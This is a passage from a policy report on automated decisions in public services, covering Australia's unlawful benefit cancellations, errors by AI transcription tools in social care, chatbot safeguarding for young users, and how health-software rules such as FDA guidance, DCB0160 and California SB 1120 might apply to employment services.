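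DEWR did less to check the providers themselves. Over two years it issued 11 warning notices and recorded seven contract breaches. It also sent 85 requests to explain inappropriate use of the framework, all after April 2024. When it had too little data to judge part of a provider's performance, it gave a rating of "moderate", the same rating a provider gets for meeting expectations. It could not say how many provider decisions jobseekers had challenged or what the outcomes of their complaints were. It has since started to record outcomes. After a review that ended in February 2025, it declined to extend 10 of its 176 provider licences.

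### Where a jobseeker can appeal

| Decision | Who makes it | Where the jobseeker can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Demerit | Provider | Back to the provider, or to DEWR as a complaint |
| Finding that she can meet her job plan | Services Australia, after five demerits | Nowhere |
| Job plan terms or suspension | Provider | Services Australia, then the Administrative Review Tribunal |
| Reduction or cancellation | Services Australia | Services Australia, then the Tribunal |

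A jobseeker can collect five demerits that no independent body will review and then enter the Penalty Zone through an assessment she cannot appeal. Each demerit brings her closer to losing her income, but none costs her money directly, which may be why the system treats them as minor. She can appeal a penalty only after she has lost the income.

She may not find out about the appeal rights she has. According to her job plan, she can appeal provider decisions that affect her payment, but the agencies told the Ombudsman that many provider decisions cannot be appealed. The standard cancellation letter gave no reason beyond the lack of a reasonable excuse and put the review information in small print at the end. In one of four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the official did not mention the right to a review.

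### The penalties that returned in October 2026

The discretion at the centre of this case is still out of use. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Duggan, announced in August 2026 that two other powers would return on 26 October. One lets the government suspend payments when someone refuses a suitable job. The other cancels the payments of a suspended jobseeker who, within four weeks, neither completes the task required to restart them (a "reconnection requirement") nor gives a valid reason. He expected the remaining powers, including cancellation for persistent failures, to return in the first three months of 2027.

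Duggan made the October date conditional on system tests, software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. DEWR confirmed that both powers returned on that date. It has also trained providers and published guides for jobseekers.

Five advocacy organisations objected in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They said that DEWR had not answered their legal questions, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its helpline for help with unfair penalties. Jobseekers who have four weeks to resolve a problem need to be able to reach the helpline.

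They also pointed out that the Digital Protections Framework was not in place. The 2022 act that created the discretion also required DEWR's secretary to make this set of rules, which must cover natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR consulted on a draft in September 2026. This safeguard was still unfinished when DEWR restarted the penalties, more than four years after the act.

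The organisations say that there were more than 80,000 cancellations under the returning rules in the year before the pause. The Ombudsman's reports covered about 440 unlawful decisions a year, so the returning power could affect many more people. Economic Justice Australia, one of the five organisations, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. The Ombudsman noted concerns about this power but did not investigate that number. Some of these people may have found work and no longer needed the payment, and DEWR will consider this when it assesses compensation.

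It is unclear how far a person considers each case under the returning rules. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) claimed that cancellations can happen "without human oversight". DEWR's promise of guidance for decision-makers suggests that staff play some part, but not necessarily that an official considers every cancellation. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR had promised that someone would comprehensively consider a jobseeker's circumstances before any reduction or cancellation for failing these duties. It also limited the removal of automation to cases "where required by law". Duggan's August statement discusses human involvement under the powers that remain paused. DEWR could settle this by publishing, for each returning power, whether the law gives a choice and which official makes it.

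### How to find a missing discretion

To produce such a list for its own tools, a service can start by marking every word in the law that calls for a judgement, such as "may", "reasonable", "appropriate" or "satisfied". For each word, it then identifies who makes the judgement, which screen they record it on, and what time and information they have. The table applies this method to the Australian framework as it operated after the 2022 amendment.

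| Judgement | Who made it | What she could record | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the jobseeker have a valid reason for missing a task? | Provider's employee | A valid reason or a demerit | After the missed task |
| Can she meet her job plan? | Services Australia official | Capable or not capable | After five demerits, in about 30 minutes |
| Did she have a reasonable excuse? | Services Australia official | An excuse or a failure | After a failure in the Penalty Zone, with payment suspended |
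| Should she lose her payment even without an excuse? | Nobody | Nothing | Never |

The last row would have exposed the mistake before the law took effect. A lawyer and someone who uses the software every day need to fill in the table together, because each knows things the other is likely to make assumptions about. They should watch an official work through a real case rather than rely on the manual, and note what the software does after she saves an entry, which is when the cancellation happened in Australia.

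The service should then list everything the software does automatically and look for the legal rule behind each action. This catches choices that designers have added. In Poland, it would have shown that no law set the quotas for the three profiles.

A gap in the table is acceptable where the law fixes the result. The service needs to repeat the exercise whenever the law, the software or the procedure changes. Here, a one-word change made a lawful automatic step unlawful, even though the software had stayed the same.

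To fill a gap, officials also need professional authority, including guidance on what to weigh, as well as a new option on the screen. Suppose DEWR added a box marked "cancel anyway?" with "yes" already ticked. The table would look complete, but an official with a queue of calls might leave "yes" ticked.

A tool can take over a decision even when a person remains involved. In Australian aged care, assessors have interviewed older people and entered their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determined what support each person got. The assessors had no power to override the result. The table therefore needs to show what assessors can change as well as what they can enter.

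### What the contract has to settle

Now suppose that a ministry pays a company to run Daniel's employment service, and the company rents its profiling tool from a software supplier. The law gives the placement decision to a caseworker. The company decides how long she has for it, and the supplier decides what she sees. If the ministry wants her to have a real choice, it has to secure the conditions for one in its contract with the company, which must then secure some of them from the supplier. The contracts should settle at least these points:

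- The ministry can inspect every rule, cut-off and automatic action in the tool.
- The supplier updates the tool by a fixed date when the law changes, at a price agreed in advance.
- The ministry can stop any automatic action the same day.
- The tool stores its recommendation separately from the caseworker's decision, and the ministry can see both.
- The company gives caseworkers a minimum time for each case and does not punish them for departures they can justify.
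- The company passes on complaints, their outcomes, and the notes that a later decision-maker will need.

Australia's experience shows why several of these matter. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had to maintain its pause manually and had no access to complaints that jobseekers made directly to providers. The Ombudsman also counted 45 people who lost payments automatically after the July 2024 decision, under a related rule that DEWR did not pause until September. A purchaser that stops one automatic action should immediately check for others with the same fault.

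Suppliers may charge more for these terms or refuse to show how their tools work, and a small council will have little bargaining power. It could buy jointly with others or choose a simpler tool. If it accepts a tool it cannot inspect, it won't be able to fill in the table, so it won't know who is making its decisions.

Outsourcing a discretion can be lawful. Australian law allows DEWR's secretary to delegate decisions to providers, but the department stays responsible for the framework and for making sure providers decide fairly. A purchaser that outsources decisions still has to know whether they are lawful and put things right when they are not. It should also keep control of policy choices such as Daniel's cut-off, since a contractor could otherwise ration help to suit its own budget.

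Some decisions may be better left out of the contract. A provider could report that someone missed an appointment, for example, and a public official could decide whether to suspend the payment. If each decision took ten minutes, the 1.37 million suspensions in 2023–24 would have required about 229,000 hours, or the work of roughly 140 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year. That cost is substantial, but modest compared with the A$1.26 billion that DEWR spent on the employment programme in 2024–25. Difficult cases may take longer than ten minutes, but officials might also find that many suspensions were unnecessary.

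### Who gets the blame

When a decision goes wrong, the easiest person to blame is the one whose name is on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, someone who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the organisation that designed or bought it.

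The Services Australia official who recorded a failure risked being blamed for the cancellation. She had formally decided on the jobseeker's excuse, and the cancellation followed from her entry. But she had not designed the software or written the procedure, and the agencies had told staff that nothing had changed. The Ombudsman directed his findings at the two agencies, which was fairer than blaming her.

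One of his recommendations was annual training on discretion for staff who make these decisions. They need it, since they had not considered the new question either. But an official could return from the course to a screen where recording a failure still cancelled the payment. If someone complained, her managers could cite her training record as proof that she should have known better. The training should therefore be introduced at the same time as the software change.

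Frontline staff are sometimes to blame. If a provider's employee hears that a jobseeker was in hospital and records a demerit anyway, she should answer for it, because she had the information and the power to do otherwise. If her employer gives her two minutes for each case or sets a target for demerits, her managers should answer for that as well.

The same applies to Daniel's caseworker. If she knew about his two years as a carer and was free to move him out of standard support, but left him there without thinking about it, the mistake is hers. If the tool hid his history, the company that chose it and the ministry that approved it are more accountable for the mistake than she is.

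## What changes when the tool writes the case notes or talks to the client?

Software that writes up Daniel's meeting can leave out his two years as a carer, even if it never scores him. His caseworker then has notes that look complete and no recommendation to disagree with. In English children's services, tools that write notes appear to be much more common than tools that score families, so many practitioners will face this problem before they face a problem with a score.

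### From a conversation to a draft assessment

Transcription tools turn a recording into text. Some also produce summaries or recommendations, and others create documents in the format that a public body already uses, according to *Transcribing trust* by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how AI affects society. Many newer tools rely on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models have made transcripts more accurate and also allow the tools to generate new text.

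Each step can add a mistake and make an earlier one harder to see. Suppose the tool mishears one word in Daniel's meeting.

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Recording | "I was home with Mum for two years. You couldn't leave her." |
| Transcript | "I was home with Mum for two years. You could leave her." |
| Summary | Daniel lived with his mother for two years and did not work. |
| Draft assessment | Main barrier to work: long gap in employment. Consider a motivation course. |

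The summary matches the transcript and the draft matches the summary, so a caseworker who compares each document with the one before it will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, she needs the recording or a good memory of the meeting. Even a perfect transcript would not have guaranteed a good summary, because summarising means leaving things out, and the software might have classed the client's caring for his mother as a detail about her and omitted it.

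An NYU guide for researchers warns that transcription tools have added text that wasn't in the audio and attributed words to the wrong speaker. In a family meeting, the second mistake could record a father's account of an argument as his daughter's. The tools can also perform worse for people with a speech impediment, an unfamiliar accent or English as a second language, who may already struggle to make officials understand them.

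When a practitioner writes her own notes, she has to choose what mattered, and that choice is part of her judgement. When the software drafts them, it makes the first selection and she edits it. If the draft lists a gap in employment as Daniel's main problem, she will probably start by thinking about the gap. She could guard against this by writing two lines about what she thinks he needs before she opens the draft.

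### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The institute published its study of these tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care, the fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025 across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The team interviewed 39 people. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that most were social workers who had used the tools, but that the team also interviewed senior managers and experts from industry and universities. Some accounts instead describe all 39 as social workers.

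One social worker found that the software had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the social worker saying that the false entry "could have had implications further on down the road". For example, if the client were a parent, a colleague might read the entry a year later while assessing whether the children were safe at home.

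Some drafts included accurate but irrelevant details. Bruff described a document that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted it to cover a child's distress at her parents' intense arguments. Other drafts had wrong names or what one interviewee called "gibberish". One social worker thought the way her tool referred to children was "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

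Social workers varied widely in how much they checked the AI-written text. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. Some interviewees were probably missing errors too, unless everyone who missed them happened to be outside the study.

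Careful reading won't catch every problem in a summary. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a false statement. If a tool described women's needs a little more mildly than men's, each summary could look reasonable by itself. Someone would have to compare hundreds of summaries to find the pattern, and social workers see only their own cases.

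The study is good evidence that these errors happen and reach official files, but it cannot show how often. It also doesn't show that handwritten notes are better. The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools, and some said the software captured things they would have forgotten. Parker accepts that a tool used responsibly may do at least as well as an overstretched social worker.

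Recording can also change the conversation. Some children disliked having a device in the room because they had bad memories of recorded police interviews. Social workers said they would not use the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia. Some councils ban the tools in statutory work, and some police forces ban them in joint meetings. Health services have their own rules. A social worker who meets a child with a police officer and a nurse may have to work out whose rules apply.

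### Public support depends on the check

Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab told the same webinar about an experiment with carers in England. The sample was 1,127, according to the slides from CELCIS. The researchers randomly gave each carer one of three descriptions of a care needs assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, software wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. In the third, software wrote the summary and nobody checked it.

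Carers rated the unchecked summary far worse on nearly everything, including whether the process was fair and treated the client as a person. When a social worker checked the summary, carers rated the process higher than handwritten notes on some points, such as transparency and gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person.

Participants were judging a written scenario, and people might react differently to a recorder in their own home. The scenario also did not define "checked". A council that tells clients a social worker checks every summary is relying on clients to trust that the check is meaningful, even if it takes two minutes.

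### What the time savings measure

The best-known English figures come from a pilot in Swindon's adult social care service. The news site News Anyway reports the government's claims that the tool cut administrative time by 63% and the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. The average assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. These were Care Act assessments, in which a council works out what care and support an adult needs.

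A fall from 4 hours to 1.5 is a 62.5% reduction, so the headline figure may simply restate the write-up figure. The news report leaves out how many assessments were involved, how they were timed and whether the 1.5 hours include checking. If they do, the saving is an impressive 2.5 hours. If a social worker spends another hour comparing the draft with the recording, the saving falls to 1.5 hours.

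Reduced note-taking alone does not seem to explain why Swindon's conversations fell from 90 minutes to 30. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that some staff had spent 30–40% of their time in complex meetings taking notes. If Swindon's staff had spent 40%, removing all the note-taking would have cut a 90-minute conversation to 54 minutes, so the other 24 minutes must have come from something else. Perhaps staff prepared better or collected some answers beforehand. Or perhaps people had less chance to talk, which would not be an improvement.

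In its pilot, Morgan's council reported savings of up to nine hours a week on administration, based on staff reports and its own data. It then trained 1,100 staff but left the tool optional, and about 300 now use it regularly. The tool probably helps those who choose to use it most, so the council can't assume that the other 800 would save as much time. Once staff have used the tool for a year, the council plans to repeat its earlier study of how they spend their time. Morgan has said the aim is better relationships with families, not larger caseloads.

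Professional Social Work Magazine reports that one manager wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. If the extra visit takes up the time the tool has saved, staff will have to check two sets of notes in a fuller day. Parker argues that services should reserve the saved time for checking notes.

Councils often buy these tools because they are short of money and staff, so they understandably mostly measure savings. Some have done much deeper evaluations that included people who grew up in care. A council that wants to know about quality could ask experienced practitioners to compare recordings with the final notes for two samples of meetings, one where the tool was used and one where social workers wrote the notes themselves. It needs both samples to tell whether the tool has made the records better or worse.

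### What the English guidance asks of councils and staff

The Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November 2026. It covers both children's and adults' services in England, and the government calls it the first guidance to do so. The Department of Health and Social Care had already published *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), a guide for adult care providers, in September.

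The November guidance is non-statutory and mainly for local authorities. According to News Anyway, it contains principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, along with practical advice. Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, said, "Organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use." She also said practitioners and their professional judgement should stay central.

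That division of work differs from the one the Ada Lovelace Institute found, in which social workers took full responsibility for the tools. A council that follows Trowler's statement would need to decide which meetings staff may record, give them time to check the drafts and investigate recurring errors. A social worker would still correct the draft and decide when not to record. A council would not break the law merely by departing from non-statutory guidance, but data protection law would still apply.

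The guidance lists several uses that need different kinds of oversight: transcribing and summarising notes, translating information, searching long case histories and identifying gaps in support. A social worker can compare a transcript with a recording in her own language, but she may be unable to check a translation. Identifying gaps is close to making a recommendation, because software that lists "no respite care" has in effect suggested respite care. If it lists no gaps, the social worker may stop looking for any.

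The departments expect to publish further resources, which may add detail. Both have been gathering practitioners' experience. *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (Social Finance, 2026) describes discussion groups that Social Finance ran for the Department for Education from June to October. For adult services, *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) collects views from suppliers and councils to inform future guidance.

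### Who answers for a mistake in the notes

The regulator Social Work England requires social workers to keep clear and accurate records and to document how they reach decisions. In Scotland, the Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC) regulates social workers and many other care staff. Morgan cited the SSSC's code when he explained that staff in his council must edit every AI-generated note and take responsibility for it before they copy it into the case system. Under both sets of rules, blaming the software for a bad note would probably not be a good defence.

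The Ada Lovelace Institute has warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors that a tool introduced. The British Association of Social Workers' magazine reported this warning, but the report is not a statement by the association on who should be liable. The association is a membership body and cannot remove anyone from the professional register.

The regulators differ more in whom they can hold to a standard. Social Work England's professional standards apply to individual social workers. The SSSC also has a code for employers, which a Scottish social worker can cite if her council allows her no time to check the notes. Neither body regulates the company that built the model, so a regulator that receives a complaint about invented suicidal thoughts can investigate the social worker who approved the note but cannot make the company fix the software.

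Social Work England has also published two studies that may help a social worker in that position. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* found that awareness of algorithmic bias was low, so it would be unfair to punish her for missing a pattern that few people in her profession have learned to look for. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025) concluded that AI was not yet reliable for predicting risk or making decisions in these services, which is a good reason to switch off any feature that turns a transcript into a recommendation.

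The institute's researchers think it is unclear who is accountable if an AI error leads to a wrong decision about someone's care. As with the Australian penalties, accountability should depend on who could have prevented the error. A council that deletes recordings straight away leaves its social workers little chance to prevent it. A supplier that knew its tool invented symptoms and told nobody would also deserve much of the blame.

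### When the client talks to the software

A practitioner can read a draft before anyone acts on it. When a jobseeker uses a chat assistant, the answer reaches them directly, and they usually can't tell if it is wrong. Peterborough council's assistant, Hey Geraldine, answers questions from staff, whose professional training may help them notice a mistake. It draws on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. The government says it has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes per interaction.

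Suppose Daniel asks his employment service's chat assistant whether he may miss Tuesday's appointment to take his mother to hospital. The answer is yes, but on Wednesday the service penalises him for missing it. Daniel needs a copy of the answer, and so does the caseworker who decides whether he had a good reason. The service should treat his reliance on the answer as a good reason, because it chose to use software to answer clients' questions. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), when it held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. It would be odd for a job centre to owe its clients less care than an airline owes its passengers, although the decision doesn't bind public services elsewhere.

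Targets can make it harder for callers to reach a person. The telephone system that DWP wanted to buy had "call deflection" among its aims. If a caller mentions suicidal thoughts and the system correctly puts her through to someone who can help, the call still counts as a failure to deflect. A purchaser should exclude such calls from the target, or the supplier will have a reason to keep them away from staff.

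Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans* reports that, under guidance for schools in England, staff should not leave social, emotional or mental health support to AI. They should also help vulnerable children understand the difference between AI and people, since a child could become attached to a chatbot. An AI assistant meant for careers questions could raise the same problem, because nobody can control what a teenager types into it.

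### A disclosure on a Friday night

Maya is now 16 and uses her council's careers assistant at 9.40 on a Friday evening. She asks whether any apprenticeships come with somewhere to live. After a few messages about catering, she writes that her stepfather comes into her room at night. Under English child protection law she is still a child, and the council may have to investigate. The table shows one way it could respond, with illustrative times.

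| Time | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 9.40 pm | The software detects a possible disclosure, stops the careers advice and alerts the duty youth worker | The manager of the chat service |
| 9.41 pm | Maya sees a message that safeguarding staff wrote in advance | The safeguarding lead |
| By 9.45 pm | The youth worker reads Maya's messages and joins the chat under her own name | The duty youth worker |
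| 9.45 pm, if nobody has joined | The system phones the council's emergency social work team | The on-call manager |
| That night | A social worker decides whether Maya is safe at home and what to do next | The emergency social worker |

Detection is difficult because Maya has not used a word like "abuse". A keyword filter would probably miss her, while a more sensitive model would also flag teenagers who are only complaining about their parents. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a month and 20 of them contain a disclosure. A model that catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 2% of other conversations would find 18, miss two and raise about 200 false alarms. Reading all 218 flagged conversations at three minutes each would take about 11 hours a month. That is little time to spend on finding 18 young people who may be in danger, but the two missed disclosures are a reason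 to keep a "talk to a person" button on the screen at all times.

The youth worker should receive Maya's exact words. If the software instead sends a summary that mentions "tension with stepfather", the worker may finish another call first. She also needs authority to contact children's social care without asking a manager, and training in how to talk to Maya without suggesting answers.

The first message should tell Maya that she has been writing to software and that a person will join her, and give that person's name and the expected wait. It should also give her the emergency number and an all-night helpline. It must not promise to keep what she has said secret, because the youth worker may have to tell someone. When the youth worker joins, she should ask whether it is safe to keep writing and how to contact Maya later, because a call to the family's landline could put Maya in more danger.

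A council that cannot staff this at night should not leave the assistant open for free conversation. It could switch to a simple vacancy search after hours, with the emergency numbers beside it. An alert that waits in an inbox until Monday would be worse than a notice saying nobody is there, because Maya might reasonably believe she had told someone.

The council should test the whole handover before launch and regularly afterwards. Staff could pose as young people and send messages at unannounced times, including bank holidays, with the misspellings and indirect hints that real teenagers use. They would count how many alerts reached a person and how long each reply took. Thirty successful tests in a row would still be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%, so the council should run hundreds of messages through the detection software. It can't call the duty worker that often,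 but a few calls on Friday nights will show whether anyone answers.

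## Which health rules protect professional judgement, and do they transfer?

Most of the law that protects Daniel covers personal data or AI in general. Health regulators and legislators have also written rules for the narrower case where software advises a professional who is accountable for the result. A job centre could easily copy much of their wording, but whether this would protect Daniel better depends partly on conditions the health rules rely on, such as a doctor's licence.

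### Software that a professional can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, federal law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when treating a patient.

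FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, recommends ways to meet this criterion, although developers may choose others. It suggests that they identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. A professional should be able to judge whether the test data resemble her own patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data about the current patient. Developers should explain the basis for the software's recommendations even when the software is proprietary, and put the most important information first so that users aren't overloaded.

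One of FDA's examples is close to Daniel's tool. The software assigns each person with chronic low back pain to one recommended pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, and a professional reviews the recommendation. FDA normally expects options rather than a directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules here if only one pathway is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA would still oversee similar software for people with acute back pain after an accident, because they may need immediate treatment. It reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that time pressure increases automation bias.

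The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA moved this time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without explaining when a decision is time-critical.

If Daniel's service adopted the test, his caseworker's screen might show:

- Recommendation: standard support, because the estimated risk is 52% and intensive support starts at 60%
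- Missing: no entry for two years of his work history
- Limits: too few carers in the test data to know how well the tool works for them
- Alternative: intensive support, which includes a personal adviser and training

The second line would probably prompt her to ask about the gap, and she would hear about his mother. But she needs time to ask. Daniel's situation isn't urgent in FDA's sense, and his meeting lasts ten minutes only because managers chose that length, but FDA's concern about too little time for checking still applies. A call screener deciding whether a child is safe tonight is closer to FDA's idea of a time-critical decision.

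The test also depends on there being a consequence for failing it, which employment services lack. If medical software fails the test, the developer may need FDA clearance before selling it. If profiling software does not show its reasons, the supplier can often tell the job centre that this is how the product works. The EU's high-risk duties will change that for some tools from December 2027. Until then, a service would have to create its own consequence, for example by refusing to buy a tool that caseworkers cannot check.

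Even for medical software, the criterion is about what the developer intends professionals to be able to do. A doctor can have all the information and still accept every recommendation without reading any of it.

### A safety officer and a list of hazards

England has two clinical risk standards for health software. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their systems, including those in adult social care. Both require a named clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician registered with a professional body, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains. The organisation also keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways a system could hurt someone and what staff will do to prevent it. A separate safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

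A hazard log for Daniel's tool could begin like this.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk leaves out years spent caring | The score is too low and the jobseeker gets no adviser or training | The screen flags gaps, and the caseworker asks about them before she sees the category |
| The caseworker sees only the category | She treats someone just below the cut-off as a clear case | The screen shows the score and the cut-off |
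| Intensive support brings compulsory appointments | Someone who cannot attend loses benefits | The caseworker asks about health and caring duties before she places anyone |
| The supplier updates the model | People move to a different category although nothing in their lives has changed | The safety officer tests the update before staff use it |

A service could easily overlook the third hazard, because the tool has recommended more help.

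The legal status of the standards is confusing. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* describes compliance as "required" under a 2012 act, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains more fully that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the present versions, which is weaker than having to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards and allowed that duty to be extended to IT suppliers. Future revisions of both standards are likely to use the new powers. NHS England consulted on both until 11 September 2026.

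The current versions of the standards date from 2018. In eleven focus groups, manufacturers, health and care providers and safety officers supported keeping the requirements mandatory. However, they identified AI governance as a gap, consistently found the compliance mechanisms insufficient, and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. A job centre that adopted the standards now would take on these weaknesses too.

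In children's services, a senior registered social worker could be the safety officer, perhaps with advice from colleagues in adult social care who already use DCB0160. A job centre could appoint a senior caseworker who knows benefits law and still meets jobseekers, but her position would be weaker than a clinician's. In Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 1* (2025), a clinician writes that having to approve safety documents adds "a very personal sense of jeopardy". This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is plausible because a clinician who signs off a dangerous system may have to answer to her regulator. The caseworker would answer only to her employer, who may be impatient to launch the system.

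The service could partly make up for this by letting her stop the tool, since without that power she will mostly be maintaining the log. It could also allow only the chief executive to overrule her, with published reasons.

### Refusals that only a clinician can make

American health insurers often check whether the treatment a doctor requests is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Large insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, have faced class actions over using AI to deny claims, according to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024). Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law on the subject, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned in *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) that AI can reinforce human bias while making it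 look mathematically neutral.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the specific medical issue may make that judgement, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups. An insurer that refuses care must give the patient written reasons and explain how to complain, and must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The state can inspect the software and impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, as Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* (2024) notes.

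California already required a clinician to make these refusals before it added the rules on software. The act sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could still have a doctor sign a hundred refusals in an hour. The doctor could hardly have considered each patient's history, but someone would have to examine her work to prove it.

Ordinary staff at the insurer may approve a request, so the clinicians can concentrate on cases where a patient might lose something. It is less clear whether software may approve a request alone, because the act does not list approval among the forbidden actions but reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. An employment or youth service could divide decisions between ordinary staff and professionals in a similar way.

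| Decision | Can software make it alone? | Who decides if not |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a course that Daniel can refuse without penalty | Yes | |
| Refuse him intensive support after he asks for it | No | A caseworker who has met him and can grant it |
| Suspend his payment after a missed appointment | No | A public official who has tried to hear his reason |
| Cancel his benefit | No | A senior official trained in benefits law, who did not report the failure |
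| Dismiss a report that a child is in danger | No | A registered social worker |
| End Maya's support from the youth service | No | A youth worker who has spoken to her |

The second row covers only people who ask for support, because a broader rule would create a lot of review work. In Sweden the tool recommended independent search in about 90% of cases. If every placement in independent search counted as a refusal of support, senior staff would have to review about nine decisions in ten. The narrower rule gives less protection to people who don't know they can ask, so the caseworker should tell everyone what intensive support offers.

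California's ban on delay would also affect some tools that supposedly only prioritise cases. It would apply to DWP's model for benefit advances, for example, if a referral holds up the payment. However, a total ban would make checks almost impossible, and California lets insurers take longer when they need an expert reviewer. They must tell the patient who will review the case and when to expect a decision. DWP could give the same information to anyone waiting for an advance.

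The act's rule on treatment that has already started may be even more useful to claimants. An insurer that decides to stop paying cannot end the care until it has told the treating doctor and the doctor has agreed a care plan. In Australia's Penalty Zone, the software suspended the payment before an official heard the jobseeker's reason. Under a rule like California's, a benefits office would keep paying until the official had decided.

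### Who answers for an AI scribe

Health services also have rules for tools that draft a professional's notes. Under the third version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, published in July 2026, an organisation should appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and make sure users approve every output before anyone acts on it. It should collect its own data on errors rather than rely on the manufacturer's. Suppliers must still meet the requirements during a pilot, which may last up to four months.

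The organisation should also find out whether some groups of patients stop seeking its services because they object to the tool. This needs more care in a job centre, where a person who stays away can lose her income. The caseworker should offer to take notes by hand and record that the jobseeker may refuse the software without penalty.

The UK's medical device regulator treats tools intended to support diagnosis or treatment as medical devices. Some tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). Boards should make sure their contracts let them check whether a tool's functions have changed, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

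An employment service could draw the same line. When the software that summarised Daniel's meeting suggested a motivation course, it moved from recording the conversation to recommending a service. The employment service should approve that feature separately, with its own entries in the hazard log. Otherwise a tool that managers bought to save typing may start to influence placements without anyone deciding that it should.

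Scotland's approach puts more emphasis on the organisation. McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) sent *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to health boards and council chief executives on 17 August, on behalf of the national health service and local government. They encourage every organisation to have an AI oversight group drawn from several professions. An existing group can do this if responsibilities are clear and it has access to the right expertise. They want AI to support rather than replace professional judgement, and advise organisations to involve trade unions early.

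The letter covers social work, so a Scottish council could apply it with very few changes to a team that supports vulnerable teenagers. But it describes the oversight group's job as identifying risks and benefits, and does not state that the group can stop a tool. The letter also cites a draft policy for Scottish councils in which ethics boards approve projects as well as monitor them, and include members of the public where possible. A youth service would do better to copy that arrangement.

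In both countries, the person who uses the scribe remains responsible for its output. NHS England expects the time saved to allow more appointments, whereas McLaughlin and colleagues hope staff will spend more time on their core role.

### Where the comparison with health breaks down

FDA defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a public body to provide health care. Its list includes clinical social workers, but job advisers would not qualify, and neither would many youth workers, who often need no licence and have no regulator. FDA treats software that gives recommendations directly to patients or carers as a device, without the exemption that applies to software for professionals. By the same reasoning, a tool for an unlicensed caseworker needs more outside scrutiny than one for a licensed professional.

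A licence also gives a professional some independence. A nurse who refuses to follow a dangerous instruction can cite duties that her employer did not write and cannot cancel. A job adviser may have only a staff handbook to cite. The employment service can assess her competence and promise not to punish her for justified overrides, but managers could later withdraw that promise unless the law or a collective agreement stops them.

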